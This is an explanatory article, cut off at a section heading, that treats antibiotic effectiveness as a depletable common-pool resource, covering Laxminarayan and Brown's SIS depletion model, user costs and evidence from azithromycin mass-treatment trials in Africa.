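# Antibiotic effectiveness as a depletable common-pool resource

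## What does it mean to call antibiotic effectiveness a shared resource?

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from growing. Every use of an antibiotic favours the bacteria that can survive it, so a drug that cured nearly every case of an infection when it was new may cure few of them decades later. Economists have studied this kind of decline since the 1970s, first for insecticides and then for medicines, and treat it as the depletion of a natural resource. The resource is the susceptibility of bacteria to the drug, since factories can keep making the drug itself for as long as people want it. Patients, doctors, farmers and drug companies all draw on the same susceptibility, and in most settings nobody controls how much of it they use.

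### How treatment uses up a drug

Doctors once commonly treated gonorrhoea with penicillin. Laxminarayan and Brown noted in *Economics of Antibiotic Resistance* (2000) that the disease had become almost completely resistant to the drug by the end of the twentieth century. Such resistance arises mainly through natural selection. Roughly one bacterium in a million resists a given antibiotic before anyone has used it. The drug kills the others and leaves the resistant one to multiply.

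This can happen quickly. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, 1,000 of them resistant, and a treatment kills 99.9% of the susceptible cells and none of the resistant ones. About a million susceptible cells survive, so the resistant share rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If the survivors grow back to a billion and are treated again, resistant cells make up about half of what is left. A third round brings them to 99.9%. In most patients the immune system clears the survivors before this can happen, but some bacteria reach other people first, and the same process then runs more slowly across a whole population. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species, on small pieces of DNA called plasmids. Laxminarayan and Brown leave this out of their model because biologists knew little about how fast it happens.

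Economists measure the stock of effectiveness, written *w*, as the share of infections caused by bacteria that the drug can still kill. Resistance is 1 − *w*. Laxminarayan and Brown used monthly records from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle for 1985 to 1996, covering *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients. The median effectiveness of the antibiotic gentamicin against it was 0.81. For tobramycin, a more expensive drug of the same class, they used 0.96. Each figure applies only to a particular drug, bacterium and place. When resistance to one drug also protects bacteria against another (cross-resistance), the two drugs share one stock. Laxminarayan and Brown assume that cross-resistance is negligible, which is a strong assumption for two drugs of the same class.

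### A private drug and a shared stock

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is both excludable and rival, so it is a private good, while street lighting is neither, so it is a public good. Fish in the open sea are rival, because one boat's catch leaves fewer for the rest, but it is hard to keep boats away from them. Economists call this kind of good a common-pool resource.

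Different parts of an antibiotic fall under each of these headings. *Property claims on antibiotic effectiveness* (Timmermann, 2021) distinguishes the knowledge of how to make the compound, which any number of people can use without depleting it, from the compound's effectiveness, which declines as more people take it. The pills themselves, and the knowledge during the years when a patent reserves it to the holder, fall under the other two headings.

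| | Easy to exclude users | Hard to exclude users |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: a course of pills | Common-pool resource: the drug's effectiveness |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: the recipe under patent | Public good: the recipe after the patent expires |

Terms for this kind of resource vary in the literature. Höjgård and Vågsholm (2010), in *Antimicrobial sensitivity as a natural resource and global public good*, call sensitivity a public good because they define a public good only by the difficulty of excluding people from it. They also describe sensitivity as finite and depletable, which makes it a common-pool resource under the two tests. Rogers Van Katwyk, Balasegaram and colleagues call it a common-pool resource in *A roadmap for sustainably governing the global antimicrobial commons*.

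Excluding people from antibiotic effectiveness is difficult in practice because many firms sell the same or related drugs in many countries, and resistant bacteria cross the borders between them. Höjgård and Vågsholm instead argue that it is virtually impossible to stop people from benefiting because sensitivity is a property of bacteria, and nobody can control where bacteria go. But a patient can benefit from sensitivity only by taking the drug, which a seller can refuse to supply. A single firm that controlled every drug drawing on the same stock of effectiveness could exclude people quite easily. The accuracy of the common-pool label therefore depends partly on who controls supply, and the label can stop being accurate when that control changes.

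The rivalry is less open to doubt. Weldon (2024), in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*, points out that even prudent and appropriate use can reduce future effectiveness, so the rivalry is not due only to misuse, such as taking antibiotics for colds, which viruses cause. Timmermann likewise regards some growth in resistance as unavoidable even under the best medical practice. Ending waste would slow the loss, but the remaining effectiveness would still have to be rationed among people who all have good reasons to use antibiotics.

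### Open access and a commons with rules

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, gives the usual account of what goes wrong with such a stock. It describes a pasture open to all. If ten herders share the pasture, an extra cow might be worth $100 to its owner but eat or trample $150 worth of grass. The ten herders share that loss equally, so the owner loses $15 and comes out $85 ahead, while the group as a whole is $50 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

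Unlike Hardin's pasture, many real pastures have rules. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, discusses the Swiss village of Törbel, where a regulation of 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the alpine meadows than they could feed over the winter. Economists therefore distinguish open access, where anyone may use the stock and no one limits the total, from a commons whose users have agreed on limits. A common-pool resource can be used under either arrangement, and the tragedy Hardin described is a problem of open access.

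Access to antibiotics is easier to control in hospitals than in the wider community. A hospital can restrict what its doctors prescribe through its formulary, the list of drugs its pharmacy stocks. Laxminarayan and Brown therefore treat effectiveness inside a hospital as a private-access resource from the administrator's point of view, and effectiveness against infections in the wider community as closer to open access. They treat the hospital as a closed system, although patients carry resistant bacteria into and out of real hospitals. Outside hospitals, most countries require a prescription. This rule limits who may buy antibiotics but not the total amount bought, and pharmacies in some parts of the world sell them without a prescription.

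In one respect, Hardin's pasture analogy makes the antibiotic problem look easier to solve than it is. His herders are all alive at the same time and could in principle meet to agree on a limit. Much of the harm from lost antibiotic effectiveness falls on future generations, as Timmermann notes, and they can't take part in an agreement made now.

### What one more treatment costs the future

An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor gets paid for. Resistance is an externality because the market price of an antibiotic covers the cost of making the drug but not the value of the bacterial sensitivity it uses up, and no market exists for that sensitivity. Economists call the missing amount the user cost, which is the future value lost when someone uses one more unit of a stock today.

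Höjgård and Vågsholm derive the user cost for a single antibiotic, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a course of treatment costs $5 to make and lowers the value of everyone's later treatment by a total of 15 cents a year, forever. At 5% interest, those losses amount to $3 today, because $3 in the bank would yield 15 cents a year. This $3 is the user cost. An imagined planner who counts all present and future costs and benefits would supply the course only to patients who gain at least $8 from it. Competing firms sell it for $5. No firm is large enough for its own sales to noticeably affect sensitivity, so none has a reason to charge the other $3, and patients who gain between $5 and $8 take courses that cost society more than they are worth. The calculation assumes that lost sensitivity never returns. If it does, the user cost is smaller.

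A user cost becomes an externality when someone other than the user loses from the stock's decline. The owner of a copper mine also faces a user cost, since a tonne dug today cannot be sold next year, but it is not an externality because the owner bears it and plans around it.

Treatment also benefits others, because a cured patient stops infecting people. If each course in the example spared other people $4 worth of illness, the planner's threshold would drop from $8 to $4, below the market price, and the market would supply too few courses. Höjgård and Vågsholm say there seems to be a consensus that the harm from resistance outweighs this benefit, and they model only the harm. They give no figures for this comparison, although in the example the relative sizes of the harm and the benefit determine whether the market supplies too many courses or too few.

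How a user cost should change over time depends on whether the stock renews itself. Copper does not, but fish breed, so a fleet can keep fishing indefinitely if it catches no more each year than the shoal replaces. For non-renewable stocks, the benchmark is a rule that the economist Harold Hotelling worked out in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). In equilibrium, the rent on a unit of the stock, which is its price minus the cost of extracting it, grows at the rate of interest. Suppose oil sells at $30 a barrel and costs $20 to pump, so the rent is $10, and the interest rate is 5%. An owner who pumps a barrel now and banks the $10 will have $10.50 in a year. If owners expect next year's rent to be only $10.20, they will pump more today, and today's price will fall. If they expect $11, they will hold oil back, and today's price will rise. The market is in equilibrium only when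 next year's rent is $10.50 and the following year's is about $11.03.

In Laxminarayan and Brown's antibiotic model, the user cost of a drug that the planner is keeping in reserve rises at the rate of interest. Once doctors start to prescribe the drug, its user cost rises more slowly because each treatment lowers the quality of what remains, much as mining leaves poorer ore.

Hotelling's market reaches this path because oil has owners, and an owner who waits collects the $10.50. A doctor who decides against a marginal prescription collects nothing, because the effectiveness saved goes to whoever prescribes next. The same is true of a firm that cuts its sales of an off-patent antibiotic that other firms also sell.

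### From insecticides to antibiotics

The idea of susceptibility as a stock came from farming, where resistance was already costing money. *A Dynamic Analysis of Production Externalities* (Archibald, McCorkle and Howitt, 1986) cites a count in which the number of resistant insect species rose from 224 in 1970 to 428 in 1980. It traces the comparison with a depletable resource to Carlson and Castle in 1972.

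Hueth and Regev (1974), in *Optimal Agricultural Pest Management with Increasing Pest Resistance*, turned the comparison into a model of one pest and one crop. Spraying carries a user cost as well as a money cost, and they suggest that growers generally ignore the user cost and so earn less than they could. This differs from Hardin's complaint because these growers are harming their own future profits. Comins, in two papers of 1977 and 1979, found that the cost of resistance is mathematically equivalent to a rise in the price of the pesticide. If a litre costs $20 and the resistance it causes costs $6, the right amount to spray is the amount that would be right if a litre cost $26 and caused no resistance. The sharing of the stock between neighbours became a separate theme. Cho (2024) cites Miranowski and Carlson (1986) for the view that farmers are slow to adopt practices that delay resistance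 partly because the susceptibility of pests is a common pool.

Tisdell (1982), in *Exploitation of Techniques That Decline in Effectiveness with Use*, wrote more generally about techniques that wear out with use. Brown and Layton (1996) brought the subject to human medicine in *Resistance economics*, which treated antibiotic resistance as an externality that builds up over time. They argued that resistance makes these drugs exhaustible, and that nobody could be sure of finding replacements or of what they would cost. Laxminarayan and Brown describe that paper as the only earlier economic work on bacterial resistance, but Höjgård and Vågsholm also list work by Phelps from 1989 and by Coast and colleagues from 1996.

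Laxminarayan and Brown added epidemiology in a paper they circulated in 2000 and published in 2001. They derived the rate of depletion from an SIS model instead of assuming it. In this standard description of an epidemic, people move from susceptible to infected and back, with no lasting immunity. Infection and effectiveness change together in their model, and they used it to work out when a hospital with two antibiotics should use each.

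### Where the likeness to oil and fish ends

Laxminarayan (2001), in *Bacterial Resistance and the Optimal Use of Antibiotics*, names three features that distinguish antibiotic effectiveness from stocks of fish, trees or copper. One is that using an antibiotic affects other people in two opposite ways. It depletes the effectiveness left for them, but curing an infection also reduces their need for antibiotics, unlike burning a barrel of oil, which leaves other people's need for oil unchanged. Advice that is sound for an oil field, such as slowing extraction when nobody counts the user cost, can therefore be wrong for an antibiotic.

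Whether antibiotic effectiveness is renewable depends on the fitness cost of resistance, which is how much less well resistant bacteria grow or survive than susceptible ones when the drug is absent. If the cost is large, effectiveness recovers when doctors stop using the drug, somewhat as a fishery does when fishing stops. If the cost is zero, effectiveness does not recover, so it is a nonrenewable resource like copper. Laboratory studies had found evidence for both cases by 2001. Laxminarayan and Brown's main model, the best-known model of effectiveness as a nonrenewable resource, assumes no fitness cost. Their own estimates from Harborview showed a positive and statistically significant cost, but they set it to zero to keep the numerical work consistent with the theory.

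A final difference is that landing a tonne of fish removes a tonne from the sea however many are left, while the effectiveness lost to a given amount of antibiotic treatment depends on how much remains. The loss is small while nearly all infections are susceptible, greatest when half are, and small again when few are. This makes it awkward to define effectiveness as a stock of remaining effective doses, as Timmermann does, following the philosopher Jasper Littmann. The number of effective doses left is not fixed in advance, since it depends on how quickly people use them and whether resistant bacteria become less common between uses.

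## How much effectiveness does each prescription use up?

How much effectiveness a course of antibiotics uses up depends on how many susceptible and resistant infections exist at the time. Laxminarayan and Brown's SIS model includes a susceptible and a resistant strain of the same bacterium, and gives a short equation for how fast treatment depletes a drug's effectiveness. The equation assumes that using antibiotics causes resistance, an assumption researchers have since tested in randomised trials.

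### From an epidemic to a rate of depletion

Let *H* be the healthy share of the population, *X* the share infected with the susceptible strain, and *R* the share infected with the resistant strain. The infected share is *I* = *X* + *R*, and effectiveness is *w* = *X*/*I*.

Each infected person passes the bacteria on at a rate β*H*, where β measures how easily the infection spreads and *H* appears because only healthy people can catch it. Infected people recover on their own at a rate *r*. Doctors treat a fraction *f* of them, whichever strain they carry, and this speeds up recovery only from the susceptible strain. Laxminarayan and Brown measure time in units that make the added recovery rate equal to 1, so one unit is roughly as long as a treated infection lasts. The two strains then change as follows:

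dX/dt = (βH − r − f)X

dR/dt = (βH − r)R

Both strains infect the same healthy people, and if resistance has no fitness cost, both last equally long in an untreated patient. Their growth rates differ only by *f*, so the ratio *R*/*X*, which is the odds of resistance, (1 − *w*)/*w*, grows at the rate *f*. After a time *t*, the odds are e^(ft) times their initial value.

To turn this into an equation for effectiveness, note that the growth rate of (1 − *w*)/*w* is −(dw/dt) divided by *w*(1 − *w*). Setting that equal to *f* gives

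dw/dt = −f·w(1 − w)

The transmission rate β and the natural recovery rate *r* drop out because they affect both strains equally. In this model, treatment stops some people from passing on the susceptible strain, which leaves more healthy people for the resistant strain to infect. It does not make any bacterium resistant or change a patient's infection from one strain to the other.

*Monopoly Pricing of an Antibiotic Subject to Bacterial Resistance* (Herrmann, 2009) treats the amount a drug adds to the recovery rate as a parameter instead of setting it to 1. The loss of effectiveness is proportional to this parameter, so a drug that adds twice as much to the recovery rate loses effectiveness twice as fast when doctors treat the same fraction of patients. The model also includes a fitness cost of resistance, which offsets the loss and can halt it if doctors treat few enough people.

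### The shape of the decline

Suppose a drug starts with an effectiveness of 0.99 and doctors treat every infected person. The odds of resistance start at 1 to 99. Effectiveness falls to 0.5 when the odds are even, which happens when e^t equals 99, or after ln 99 ≈ 4.6 units of time. If doctors treat half of the infected people, it takes about 9.2 units.

| Time, everyone treated | Time, half treated | Odds of resistance | Effectiveness *w* | Loss per unit of time, everyone treated |
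|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.229 |
| 4.6 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 12 | 4.1 | 0.20 | 0.158 |
| 8 | 16 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.031 |

Effectiveness declines along a logistic curve, so the rate of loss is about 25 times greater at an effectiveness of 0.5 than at 0.99. Loss is slow when nearly all infections are susceptible, because there are few resistant ones to multiply, and slow again when nearly all are resistant, because few susceptible ones are left for the drug to remove.

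Much of the depletion is hard to see because resistance rises slowly at first. If one infection in a million is resistant when doctors begin to use a drug, it takes 13.8 units of universal treatment to reduce the drug's effectiveness to 0.5. Resistance doesn't reach 1% until doctors have given 9.2 units, or two thirds of that treatment.

Laxminarayan and Brown estimated from Seattle hospital records that a treated susceptible infection lasted about 11 days. In their model, a drug's effectiveness would then fall from 0.99 to 0.5 in seven weeks if every infected patient received it, or in nearly three years if only one in 20 did. Penicillin took decades to fail against gonorrhoea, so the model is more useful for describing the shape of a decline than for predicting when it will happen.

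### What one prescription costs

In this model, the odds of resistance depend only on cumulative treatment, which is the treated fraction added up over time. Treating everyone for two units of time and then nobody for two leaves the same effectiveness as treating half of the patients for all four. Spreading treatment more evenly does not increase the total amount of treatment a drug can provide, but it does change which patients benefit.

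The equation uses the fraction of patients treated rather than the number of prescriptions, so the effect of one prescription depends on how common the infection is. If a drug has an effectiveness of 0.5 and a town has 1,000 infected people, treating one of them for one unit of time makes *f* equal to 0.001 and lowers effectiveness by 0.00025. With only 100 infected people, the same treatment lowers it by 0.0025, ten times as much, because the person cured is a larger share of those spreading the susceptible strain.

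A prescription uses up more effectiveness when infections are few, but the harm also depends on how many infections come later. If a town continues to have 100 cases instead of 1,000, each point of lost effectiveness affects a tenth as many patients, which cancels out the greater loss per prescription. If cases are only temporarily low, the prescription does more harm.

A low number of cases may well be temporary, as the model's second equation shows. Adding the equations for the two strains gives the change in total infection:

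dI/dt = (βH − r − f·w)I

Treatment lowers infection through the term *f*·*w*, so it lowers infection less as effectiveness falls. If β is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, infection settles at 60% of the population without treatment. If doctors treat a fifth of the infected with a fully effective drug, infection falls towards 20%, then climbs back to 60% as the drug fails. Laxminarayan and Brown's simulations show the same dip and rebound. The infections avoided in the meantime benefit others, which offsets part of the user cost.

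### Infections that fit, and bacteria that do not

The derivation assumes a closed population and no immunity after recovery. It also assumes that nobody carries both strains at once, which Laxminarayan and Brown consider reasonable when only a small share of the population is infected.

They also assume that the resistant strain is already present. If *w* is exactly 1, the equation gives a loss of zero no matter how much doctors use the drug. The model therefore describes how resistance spreads once it exists, but not how long it takes for a mutation or an imported case to introduce it. For a new drug, that wait could be a large part of its useful life.

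Laxminarayan and Brown say the model generally suits tuberculosis, gonorrhoea and infections with *Pseudomonas*, because the bacteria responsible do not normally live in the people they infect. It does not suit *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the intestine, or the pneumococcus (*Streptococcus pneumoniae*), which lives in the nose and throat. Both are commensals, bacteria that usually live in the body without harming it, although both can cause serious disease. *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration* (Juma, Luoma and colleagues, 2026) found pneumococci in about nine out of ten children aged 4 to 14 months in Mali, and *E. coli* in more than eight out of ten.

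Commensals are exposed to an antibiotic whenever the person carrying them takes one, for any reason. In the SIS model, giving the drug to someone who does not have the infection has no effect on resistance. But an antibiotic taken for a cold, which does nothing for the patient, still favours resistant pneumococci in the nose and resistant *E. coli* in the gut. A suitable model would therefore count the share of all carriers who take the drug, which is close to the share of the whole population who take it. It would also need to let people carry several strains at once, so that selection happens within each person as well as between people.

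### Testing the premise on individuals

By the time Laxminarayan and Brown wrote, doctors had plenty of evidence that antibiotic use and resistance were correlated. McGowan's 1983 survey, which they cite, listed studies in which resistance rose with use and others in which it fell when use fell. Resistance was also more common in the parts of hospitals that used antibiotics most. But the sickest patients receive the most antibiotics and are also exposed to other patients' bacteria for longest, so such a correlation can't show how much of the resistance the drugs caused.

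In a randomised trial published in *The Lancet* in 2007, Surbhi Malhotra-Kumar of the University of Antwerp and colleagues gave 224 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one of two macrolides, a class of antibiotics that doctors often prescribe for respiratory infections. According to NEJM Clinician, the courses were three days of azithromycin or seven days of clarithromycin. The researchers then measured what share of the streptococci in the volunteers' throats was resistant to macrolides.

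Just after treatment, the share of resistant bacteria was 53 percentage points higher with azithromycin than with placebo, and 50 points higher with clarithromycin. Patient Care Online's *Proof Nailed Down that Antibiotics Use Leads to Resistance* reported that the effect of a single course was still detectable after 180 days, but 105 of the volunteers had dropped out by then. Clarithromycin caused the smaller rise but favoured a gene that gives a higher level of resistance, so the share of resistant bacteria does not fully measure a drug's effect on them.

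Trials in young children have found shorter effects. *Effect of Single-dose Azithromycin on Pneumococcal Carriage and Resistance* (Coulibaly, Kiemde and colleagues, 2022), a trial in Burkina Faso, found more pneumococcal resistance 14 days after a single dose than after a placebo, but no difference at six months. *Effect of 3 Days of Oral Azithromycin on Young Children*, a trial in children with diarrhoea, found almost no difference after 90 days. About 24% of *E. coli* samples were resistant in each group, as were 28% of pneumococcal samples after azithromycin and 26% after placebo. Resistance among household contacts did not differ between the groups either.

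These results are weaker evidence against lasting harm than they seem. A treated child soon picks up bacteria again from neighbours, most of whom have not taken the drug. If the treatment has slightly raised resistance across the neighbourhood, children in the placebo group catch the resistant bacteria too, and comparing the groups won't show the increase. The SIS equation describes this shared loss. To measure it, researchers have to compare treated communities with untreated ones.

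### Mass treatment in Africa

Programmes that give azithromycin to whole communities make this possible. Some aim to eliminate trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. *Antibiotic Selection Pressure and Macrolide Resistance in Nasopharyngeal Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Skalet, Cevallos and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial in 24 small administrative areas of Ethiopia. In 12 areas, chosen at random, health workers offered every child aged 1 to 10 a dose every three months for a year. In the other 12, treatment began only after that year.

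Before treatment, 6.3% of the pneumococci cultured from children's noses were resistant to azithromycin. A year later, the figure was 62.3% in the treated areas and 11.6% in the untreated areas. Children in the two groups were then about equally likely to carry pneumococci (78% and 82%), so resistant strains had largely replaced susceptible ones. The odds that a child's pneumococci were resistant were 13 times as high in the treated areas. If each of the four rounds multiplied the odds by the same factor, as in the SIS equation, each round nearly doubled them.

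Later programmes, which aimed to prevent child deaths, have had far milder effects on resistance. The MORDOR trial in Niger treated children under five twice a year, and *Temporal Trends in Phenotypic Macrolide and Nonmacrolide Resistance for Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Hazel, Arzika and colleagues, 2023) measured resistance in some of its communities after three years. AVENIR, a later trial in Niger, randomised 3,000 communities and compared treating all children aged 1 to 59 months with treating only infants under 12 months. *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx* (Doan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's effects on resistance in 150 of those communities. The LAKANA trial in Mali treated only infants. *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival* (Haidara, Adubra and colleagues, 2025) reported deaths across its 1,151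 villages, and Juma and colleagues measured resistance in 58 of them.

| Trial | Who received azithromycin | Macrolide resistance, treated against comparison group | Child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Ages 1–10 years, four times in a year | 62.3% against 11.6% of pneumococci | Not measured in this study |
| Niger, MORDOR | Under-fives, twice a year | 14.6% against 8.9% of pneumococci (not significant) | 18.1% lower |
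| Niger, AVENIR | Ages 1–59 months, twice a year | Resistance genes in the gut 1.16 times as abundant | 13.9% lower |
| Niger, AVENIR | Ages 1–11 months, twice a year | 1.04 times as abundant (not significant) | No significant fall |
| Mali, LAKANA | Ages 1–11 months, twice a year | 14.5% against 13.4% of pneumococci | 11.8 against 11.9 per 1,000 person-years |
| Mali, LAKANA | Ages 1–11 months, four times a year | 17.2% against 13.4% of pneumococci (not significant) | 11.3 against 11.9 per 1,000 person-years (not significant) |

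The figures roughly support the idea that the fraction of people treated matters. In Niger, treating all young children raised resistance in the gut, but treating only infants did not detectably raise it. *Effect of Biannual Azithromycin Distribution to Infants on Community Gut Resistome* also reports no detectable increase in resistance among children under five in Burkina Faso when only infants received the drug. In Mali, a year after the last round, 5.1% of *E. coli* were resistant in the placebo villages, 6.4% in villages that had received two rounds a year and 9.1% in those that had received four, although chance could explain differences of this size.

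In the Malian study, Juma and colleagues took their main measurement about a year after the last round of azithromycin, in children aged 4 to 14 months, most of whom were born after distribution ended. The result shows that little resistance was left in the villages by then, but it doesn't rule out that treatment had selected for resistance earlier. Their surveys during the programme found no clear differences either, but they tested fewer samples in those years.

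The trials also disagree about how much each round of treatment increases resistance. Judging from MORDOR's figures, each of six rounds raised the odds of resistance by about 10%. That is far less than the near doubling in Ethiopia, and the MORDOR increase may be due to chance. Among the other trials Juma and colleagues list, resistance rose in Malawi and in one Tanzanian study, but a different Tanzanian trial and studies in the Gambia and Côte d'Ivoire found no increase. The programmes treated different age groups at different intervals, and the Ethiopian researchers took their swabs only three months after a dose.

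Resistance may also stop rising while treatment continues. In Niger, resistance genes in the gut appeared to level off after two or three years. Thomas Lietman, an investigator on both Niger trials, has suggested that this is because children stop receiving the drug at 59 months, according to CIDRAP's *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5*. In a closed SIS model without a fitness cost, steady treatment always drives effectiveness towards zero, with no such plateau.

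A prescription can also use up the effectiveness of other drugs. Laxminarayan and Brown treat each drug's effectiveness as a separate stock, but *Co-selection of genetic antibiotic resistance* (2025) found that six rounds of azithromycin in Niger also favoured genes for resistance to tetracycline and to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which belong to different classes. A likely explanation is that the same bacteria often carry several resistance genes, so a drug that selects for one also selects for the others. Doan and colleagues looked for this effect in AVENIR and did not find it. Where it does occur, a dose of azithromycin has a user cost that tracking azithromycin resistance alone would miss.

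### Lives saved against effectiveness lost

The deaths column shows the benefit gained for the effectiveness lost. So far, the regimens that avoided increasing resistance have not reduced deaths. Besides the trials in Niger and Mali, *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children* covered about 300,000 infants in Burkina Faso and found 2.6 deaths per 1,000 person-years with azithromycin and 2.5 with placebo. In 2020, the World Health Organization recommended that programmes treat only infants, to limit resistance. Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali now treat children up to 59 months instead.

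AVENIR also provides a rare measurement of how treating some people protects others. Infants were eligible for azithromycin whether their community treated all young children or only infants, but their death rate was 17% lower where older children received it too. The natural explanation is that treated older children passed fewer infections to infants, as in the equation for total infection. A planner who counted only the increase in resistance genes would miss this benefit.

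Doan and colleagues counted genes in pooled samples, so a 16% increase in a gene's abundance does not mean that 16% more infections are untreatable. All of these trials measured bacteria, mostly commensals, that healthy or mildly ill children carry, whereas *w* is the susceptible share of infections. A follow-up trial, AVENIR II, is now sampling children who come to health posts with respiratory and gastrointestinal disease.

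### Comparing countries

No one can randomise whole countries, so estimates of the worldwide effect of antibiotic use rely on correlations. Singer, Gleason and colleagues (2026) published the largest recent analysis, *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*. They combined tests on more than 30 million bacterial samples from 114 countries, for 2000 to 2018, with estimates of each country's use of each antibiotic class. For each pairing of a bacterium and a drug class, they estimated an elasticity, the percentage change in resistance associated with a 1% change in use. They adjusted for income and broad differences in health and population.

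The link was strongest for *Acinetobacter*, pneumococci, *Staphylococcus aureus*, *Pseudomonas* and *E. coli*. Singer and colleagues estimate that if the world used 10% less of every class of antibiotic, about 38,000 fewer people a year would die because of resistance. That is roughly 3% of the 1.14 million deaths attributed to resistance in 2021, so on average a 1% cut in use corresponds to a drop of about a third of 1% in these deaths. The 38,000 deaths are only 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease.

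These estimates do not fit easily with the depletion equation. In that equation, resistance depends on total past use, so a country that uses 10% less of a drug still reaches the same resistance but takes about 11% longer. An estimate of deaths avoided every year instead assumes that lower use makes resistance settle at a lower level, which requires some process that restores susceptibility. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that resistance may not be reversible, and they repeated the calculation with elasticities half and twice as large.

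The correlation may also reflect other differences between countries, and most of the data came from rich countries. Singer and colleagues left out sexually transmitted infections such as gonorrhoea because national antibiotic use is a poor measure of what the people most at risk take. Gonorrhoea is one of the diseases that the SIS model suits best, so this evidence is less directly relevant to the model than its size suggests.

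### Spread and sanitation

A country's resistance also depends on how easily bacteria spread. In the model, better sanitation does not change how fast effectiveness falls if doctors keep treating the same fraction of patients, because β drops out of the depletion equation. But it reduces the number of infections, including resistant ones. In the earlier example, once the drug has failed completely, 60% of people have a resistant infection. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces that to 20%, which no cut in prescribing could achieve at that stage.

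Real populations are not closed, so the spread of resistant bacteria can also change effectiveness itself. Laxminarayan and Brown note that poor infection control has helped resistant strains move quickly through hospitals. Doan and colleagues found more resistance in untreated communities in their part of Niger than earlier trials had found, although the last mass distribution of azithromycin against trachoma there was in 2013. They attribute this to wider use of antibiotics in general and to more transmission of resistant bacteria, but could not separate the two effects. In Mali, *E. coli* became more resistant to ceftriaxone, which is unrelated to azithromycin, in both placebo and treated villages.

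Cleaner water, sanitation and vaccines can also reduce antibiotic use by preventing illness. Singer and colleagues chose a 10% cut partly because earlier studies suggest that such measures could achieve it. Cutting use this way means fewer infections of every kind, whereas restricting prescriptions alone may leave some people with treatable infections untreated. That risk is greatest in low- and middle-income countries, where limited access to antibiotics contributes to an age-adjusted death rate from bacterial disease more than three times that of rich countries.

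## How should a planner spend effectiveness over time?

A hospital with two antibiotics for the same infection can give every patient one drug until it fails and then switch to the other, or it can use both from the start. The depletion equation shows how much effectiveness each policy uses up, but choosing between them also means weighing cures now against cures later. Laxminarayan and Brown treat this as a problem for an administrator who controls both drugs and values present and future patients equally, apart from a discount for delay.

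### The administrator's problem

Let *f*1 and *f*2 be the fractions of infected patients who receive each drug, and *w*1 and *w*2 the effectiveness of the two drugs. A cure is worth *b* dollars. Drug 1 is free and drug 2 costs *c* dollars per patient. Each infection also costs *s* dollars per unit of time for as long as it lasts. If *I* is the infected share of the population, the net benefit at any moment is

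I·[b(f1·w1 + f2·w2) − c·f2 − s]

The planner chooses *f*1 and *f*2 at every moment to maximize the sum of these net benefits over all future time, discounted at an interest rate ρ. Only faster recovery counts as a cure, so a patient whose infection resists the drug gets nothing from it. Laxminarayan and Brown also assume that *s* is large enough for the net benefit to fall as infections rise. Without that assumption, the planner could gain by having more sick people to cure.

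Three equations limit what the planner can do:

dw1/dt = −k·f1·w1(1 − w1)

dw2/dt = −f2·w2(1 − w2)

dI/dt = [β(1 − I) − r − f1·w1 − f2·w2]·I

The first two equations are the depletion equation for each drug. *k* is the speed at which drug 1 loses effectiveness relative to drug 2. If *k* is 0.1, treating a given share of patients with drug 1 raises the odds of resistance to it a tenth as fast as treating the same share with drug 2 raises the odds of resistance to drug 2. The third equation describes infection, which falls faster when treatment works. No patient receives both drugs, so *f*1 and *f*2 cannot add to more than 1.

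### What a treatment has to be worth

Laxminarayan and Brown solve the problem with a Hamiltonian, a standard tool for decisions whose effects build up over time. It adds to the present net benefit the value of whatever the present choice does to each stock:

H = net benefit now + μ1·(dw1/dt) + μ2·(dw2/dt) + φ·(dI/dt)

Here μ1 and μ2 are the user costs of the two drugs, per unit of effectiveness. The term φ is the value of one more unit of infection, and it is negative because infection does harm. Given these values, the planner can treat a problem over all future time as a series of separate decisions, choosing at each moment the *f*1 and *f*2 that maximize *H*.

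Giving drug 2 to slightly more patients leaves *H* unchanged when

(b − φ)·w2·I = c·I + μ2·w2(1 − w2)

The left side is the benefit of treatment, which the planner gets only if the drug works. It consists of the cure, worth *b*, and preventing the infections that the patient would have passed on, worth −φ. The right side is the price of the drug plus the user cost of the effectiveness that the treatment destroys. The condition for drug 1 has no price term, and its user cost is k·μ1·w1(1 − w1).

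Suppose a cure is worth $200 to the patient and prevents $50 worth of illness in other people, and the drug works in 80% of cases. The expected benefit of a treatment is then 80% of $250, or $200. If the drug costs $43, the planner should prescribe it as long as the treatment destroys less than $157 worth of future effectiveness.

Because *H* is linear in *f*1 and *f*2, a drug whose benefit exceeds its full cost is worth giving to as many patients as possible. Laxminarayan and Brown conclude that every infected patient should receive one drug or the other. Once everyone is treated, a drug's benefit no longer has to equal its cost. The planner uses the drug with the larger surplus of benefit over cost, and uses both only when their surpluses are equal.

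Treating everyone is right only while there is a surplus. The user cost of treating one patient is μ2·w2(1 − w2) divided by *I*, so it grows as infections become rarer. A planner who expected a rare infection to become common again might do better to leave some patients untreated for now to preserve the drug's effectiveness.

### The better drug first

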